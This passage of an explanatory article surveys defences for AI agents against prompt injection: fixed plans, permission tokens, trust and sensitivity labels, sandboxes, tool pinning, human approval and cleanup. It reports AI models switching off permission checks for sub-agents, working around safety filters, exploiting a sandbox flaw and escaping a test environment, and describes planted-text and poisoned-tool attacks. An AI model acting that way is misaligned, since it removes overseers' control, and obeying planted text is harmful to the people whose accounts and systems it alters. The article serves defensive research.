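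Most failures came from planning too early. An ordinary agent that finds signs of a break-in on a second machine will search that machine next, whereas a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for it. In other cases, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the coordinator's program continued without detecting the mismatch. Developers also have to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes code to process results it never receives.

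### Limiting permissions and following the data

Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage even when an attacker has fed the model false information. Most of the security team's repair jobs involve unblocking an address or resetting an ordinary account. If the repair agent had no access to administrators' accounts, the outsider's plan would fail at the last step. The team would have to do the rare repairs to those accounts by hand.

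Broad permissions are still common. Hegelich and colleagues report that a defence contractor connected a personal coding agent to an unclassified Pentagon network in 2026 and gave it administrator credentials. The agent ran there for two months and leaked passwords and a map of the network. In October, during a theft that affected about $6.34 billion at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the attackers used an internal AI tool to get from one developer's machine to two more engineers. A model better at ignoring planted text might not have helped, because the attackers already controlled the developer's machine.

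Hegelich and colleagues' design gives each agent a digital token that lists what it may do. An agent can pass on a token with fewer rights but never with more. The coordinator could therefore give the repair agent the right to unblock one address for one hour, and no message could expand that to include disabling an account.

Tokens do not stop a series of permitted steps from adding up to a theft, so the design also labels data. One label records how far the system trusts the data, on a scale of four levels, and the other whether it is sensitive. The labels stay with the data when agents copy it into shared files. The researchers tested this on 12 five-step attacks and 12 harmless jobs:

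| Rule | Attacks blocked | Harmless jobs refused |
|---|---|---|
| Check each action against the task, without remembering earlier ones | 8 of 12 | – |
| Lock risky actions once the agent has read anything untrusted | – | 10 of 12 |
| Follow both labels through every step | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The middle row shows the drawback of the simplest defence against the lethal trifecta, which is to stop an agent from sending anything once it has read a stranger's text. Coding jobs often begin with a stranger's bug report, so the rule stops the work almost immediately. Finer labels avoided this problem in the experiment, but 12 attacks and 12 jobs are too few to be conclusive.

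With labels, people must also make a hard decision about when checked or summarised text counts as trusted again. If it never does, nearly everything in a busy system ends up untrusted. If the rule is too loose, an attacker can make malicious text trusted just by getting it summarised. Labels also record only where a statement came from, so they don't show whether a trusted source is right.

Enforcement has to stay outside the model in any case, because a permission check doesn't reliably limit an agent that can switch it off for its sub-agents. Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards) started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, or worked around safety filters or faulty permission controls. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and no attacker was involved.

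### Isolating execution

In one test of an agent that used Bash, a common command line, over 75% of malicious commands ran without a sandbox, and nearly all failed with one. The sandbox limited what any command could reach, so it did not need to recognise an attack. Sandboxing did much better than warnings against AgentWorm for the same reason.

Isolation protects the machine an agent runs on better than it protects accounts on other systems. The repair agent must change firewall rules and user accounts on other systems, so its sandbox has to let those calls through. A harmful call to the account tool looks the same from outside as a useful one. The log reader's sandbox can be much tighter because that agent only needs to contact the log server.

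Sandboxes also have software flaws. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited one to read files beyond its environment, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. Earlier, in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment through the software that supplied their code packages. The few connections that a sandbox leaves open therefore need to be secured as carefully as the rest of the sandbox.

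### Checking tools, agents and actions

**Tool pinning** defends against rug pulls. When the user approves a tool, the client stores a fingerprint, a short code computed from the tool's name, description and schema. If the definition changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and the client asks for approval again. This would have caught the change to the fact-of-the-day tool in the WhatsApp demonstration on its second launch.

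Pinning a tool's description preserves whatever the user approved, even if it was poisoned from the start. It also doesn't cover code running on someone else's server, which the operator can change without changing the description. If the tool runs on the user's own machine, the client can pin the package as well. But legitimate tools change often, and each update forces a choice between reviewing the new version and staying on an old one that may have known flaws.

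**Signed identities** would stop an outsider from posing as the coordinator. Like signed agent cards, they do not help against a genuine agent that has been deceived, such as the log reader.

**Human approval** means that a person reviews an agent's decision before the agent acts on it. It works best when requests are rare and the person can see the evidence. For example, a reviewer asked whether to disable a compromised administrator's account is inclined to approve, but would probably refuse if the request also stated that "the only evidence is text typed into a username field".

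Frequent approval requests weaken this protection. Hegelich and colleagues warn that it fails if people keep approving dangerous actions without understanding them, and they want the software to teach its users over time. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the auto mode classifier now makes many of these decisions by default. This saves the user's attention for the cases that need it, but it means relying on another model. Approval can also come too late to protect confidentiality, since an agent may have put a secret into a search query long before it asks to send an email.

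### Cleaning up afterwards

Once the security team discovers the attack, it can easily switch the administrator's account back on. The harder work is correcting the ticket, removing any memory entry based on the false report, and finding out what other agents did after reading the ticket or the entry. If the team misses one copy of the false report, an agent may disable the account again next month.

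The labels used to block attacks could also help a team clean up after one, because they record which outside text each ticket and memory entry came from. Without them, the team would have to search for a false claim that several agents may have reworded. Restoring every agent's memory from before the attack might be quicker, but it would also erase the legitimate entries made since.

Researchers have paid little attention to what to do after an attacker gets in, and have proposed far more ways to keep attackers out. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, two concern recovery, a category that includes revoking access, notifying those affected and keeping records for an investigation. They count removing poisoned memories and rolling back software packages separately, as corrective safeguards, so the literature offers more than two ways to repair a system.

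### How much anyone has tested

Truong-Le and colleagues also paired safeguards with the attacks that each is supposed to stop, which gave 660 pairs. Researchers had tested 278 of these pairs (42%). Protection was strong in 32 pairs (12% of those tested and 5% of the total), meaning that the safeguard addressed the main cause of the attack and left little chance of success under the test conditions.

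The effectiveness of the safeguards in the other 382 pairs is unknown, and some may work well. The count also gives every pair equal weight, regardless of how common the attack is. A "strong" rating applies only to the conditions of each test, so a safeguard rated strong against fixed attacks could be less effective against a persistent attacker.

Chu looked for gaps differently, using the grid of seven layers and four timescales. Seven of the 28 cells contain no published defence, and three of those seven contain documented attacks. The cells without a defence include attacks through installed tools and packages at both of the slower timescales, such as a skill that works harmlessly for months before it becomes malicious. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that develop over several sessions or longer, so a developer would have to build a test to find out whether a defence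 works against the poisoned note about the backup provider.

The survey covers only 18 papers on defences, and its search ended in April 2026. It leaves out most of what companies have built but not published, so an empty cell in the grid shows a lack of public research. Some products may be better protected than the grid suggests, but their customers have no way of checking.

### Will better models solve the problem?

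The case for optimism is that models are quickly getting better at resisting attacks. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers given ten attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 33.6% of cases, against Opus 5 in 3.6% and against Fable 5.1 in 0.7%. The attacks changed between tests, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the downward trend is clear. If it continues, companies will find it hard to justify a design that gives up 13 of every 100 tasks to prevent attacks that almost never work.

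Some experts think prompt injection can only be contained, because no defence is guaranteed to stop it. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre expects that developers may never eliminate it. Hegelich and colleagues write that "intelligence may propose actions, but it must never define its own authority". On this view, a lower attack success rate is welcome but does not change what an agent should be allowed to do.

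The two sides disagree mainly about the failures that remain. Attackers look for these failures, reuse the ones they find and can try thousands of targets. This makes a failure rate of 0.1% more serious than the same rate of random accidents, which would be tolerable for many purposes. The low rates published so far come mostly from attacks developed against other models. The optimists would have much stronger support if Fable 5.1 also did well against skilled attackers who had spent months working on it.

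Even if better training makes a log-reading agent ignore every planted instruction, the agent must still report what the logs contain and may accept a false statement in them as true. Success rates do not measure this limit. CaMeL does not solve the problem either, although it prevents the false statement from triggering new actions.

For now, the evidence favours containment wherever a single successful attack would do serious harm. An attacker who sends a thousand emails at a success rate of 0.1% can expect one to succeed. That one might produce a misleading summary if the agent only reads mail, or an open firewall if the agent can change the firewall's rules. Better models may well be enough protection for an agent that only reads mail.

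Containment also hinders some agents more than others. The log reader cannot change anything, and a fixed plan would hinder it most because it has to follow clues as it finds them. The repair agent does a few predictable jobs, so it would be hindered much less by a fixed plan, narrow tokens and a requirement that a person approve anything that affects an administrator.
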